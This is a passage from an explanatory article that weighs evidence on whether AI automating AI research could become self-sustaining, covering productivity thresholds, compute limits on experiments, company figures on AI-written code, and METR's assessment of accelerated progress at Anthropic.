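1. Past models gained one point for about every 15% increase in the computing power used to train them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 15% more efficient software has the same effect.
2. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort.
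3. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a one-point gain in capability raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Nobody has measured that last response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from engineers' reports. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By the time models scored 16 points higher, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% a point, while 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold rise.

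Even 9% may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, and engineers' labour is only one input to research. But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point was rising. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 3%, each of the last eight would have had to raise it by more than 15% to produce the same fourfold rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is increasing, so the loop could pass the threshold soon even though its average strength has been too low.

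The paper also gives a rough exchange rate between better copies and more copies. A 2023 study implies that improving a model by one point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35% more copies of the old one. At that rate, a one-point improvement would raise research effort by 15% only if AI workers accounted for at least half of all research spending, assuming companies divide their budgets sensibly between people, experiments and AI workers. No company has published that share, and the exchange rate may have changed since 2023.

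A loop that passed the 15% test might still accelerate only the narrow capabilities that help improve AI software. Copies can practise these quickly because a computer can check the results, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. Broad capabilities, which most of the economy needs, may depend on data that take longer to collect. The number of copies could then grow very quickly, and each copy could become much better at speeding up its successors without getting much better at running a hospital.

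Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI research to advance in spurts, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no number of copies can make it more than twice as efficient on that chip. Progress would slow again unless AI also began to speed up the parts that had become the bottleneck.

### Experiments need chips too

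Thinking of a new training method takes far fewer resources than finding out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training runs for its products used about 10%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power. Tadepalli reports that the answer depends on which computing power matters. If all research computing counts equally, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 2.6, so extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. If the important input is the number of experiments close to the scale of the largest models, σ is about zero, so adding researchers without adding such experiments, or the reverse, achieves nothing.

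Suppose a developer can run 100 large experiments a month, and 1,000 copies already propose more than enough ideas to fill them. With 10,000 copies, the developer would have more ideas but could run no more experiments. More efficient software would reduce the compute each experiment needs. But if the developer also used that software to train more advanced models, and experiments had to grow in proportion, it could still run only 100 a month. Chan and colleagues say a software-driven explosion does not look possible if experiments have to grow this way.

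It is unclear whether large experiments are essential to AI research. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and copies might learn to do this better. Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. If large experiments are essential, the quality of the copies will matter more than their number, because a better researcher can choose the most promising ideas to test.

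Neither Tadepalli's two returns nor the 49% reflects this constraint. Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that the AI researchers themselves run on.

### What AI companies report

The clearest evidence of more copies comes from OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how much AI labour OpenAI used, but is little evidence of what that labour achieved. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that it uses AI in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas, which is also little evidence of results. If ideas were getting harder to find, a company could use far more AI labour without improving its models any faster.

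Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company is delegating more of its AI development to AI, reports that its engineers added about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues quote this figure.

Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote a post about the eightfold rise. In the discussion, one reader pointed out that if half of programmers' time had gone to other essential work, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code, as in the solar roof example. An eightfold rise suggests either that code can replace some of the other work or that much of the additional code is less useful. In one example of the second possibility from the discussion, faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

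Two other figures from Anthropic are better evidence of what each copy can do. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that the copies are getting better at the kind of judgement that matters most if experiments are scarce.

The other figure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share is close to what Tadepalli calls capability, but it measures the work AI does, not all the work it could do.

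The figure also allows a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate. The share of work that needed closer human involvement fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate that would halve it in a year. Tadepalli's main estimates imply a fall of about 92% a year. Using Anthropic's slower rate in Tadepalli's formula, with everything else unchanged, reduces the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1. Five months of data from one company is too little to settle whether capability is improving fast enough, but it is a reason to doubt that it is doing so by a wide margin.

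#### Whether progress has become faster

All these figures describe work inside the loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly new models improve as a result. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their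 scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Outsiders cannot properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

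The assessment is good evidence that copies are getting better more quickly, but it does not show how much of the speed-up came from more AI workers and how much from better ones. According to Globaia, METR found that AI mainly helps human researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. For now, then, AI's role in this research is closer to that of a tool that makes researchers more productive than to that of an additional researcher.

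A faster pace also doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. That would require progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff, and Anthropic has been adding both. A new method can also speed up progress by itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index nearly doubled in April 2024, around when developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR's comparison period starts just before that change, so the doubling at Anthropic is relative to a pace that was already unusually fast.

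Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a developer meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing that Cotra quotes, Anthropic was more cautious, writing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress.

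Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But a much better assistant could double researchers' pace once without leading to further speedups. For the acceleration to compound, the faster research would have to produce models that speed up research again by a similar factor. Cunningham and colleagues' 15% test is meant to detect this.
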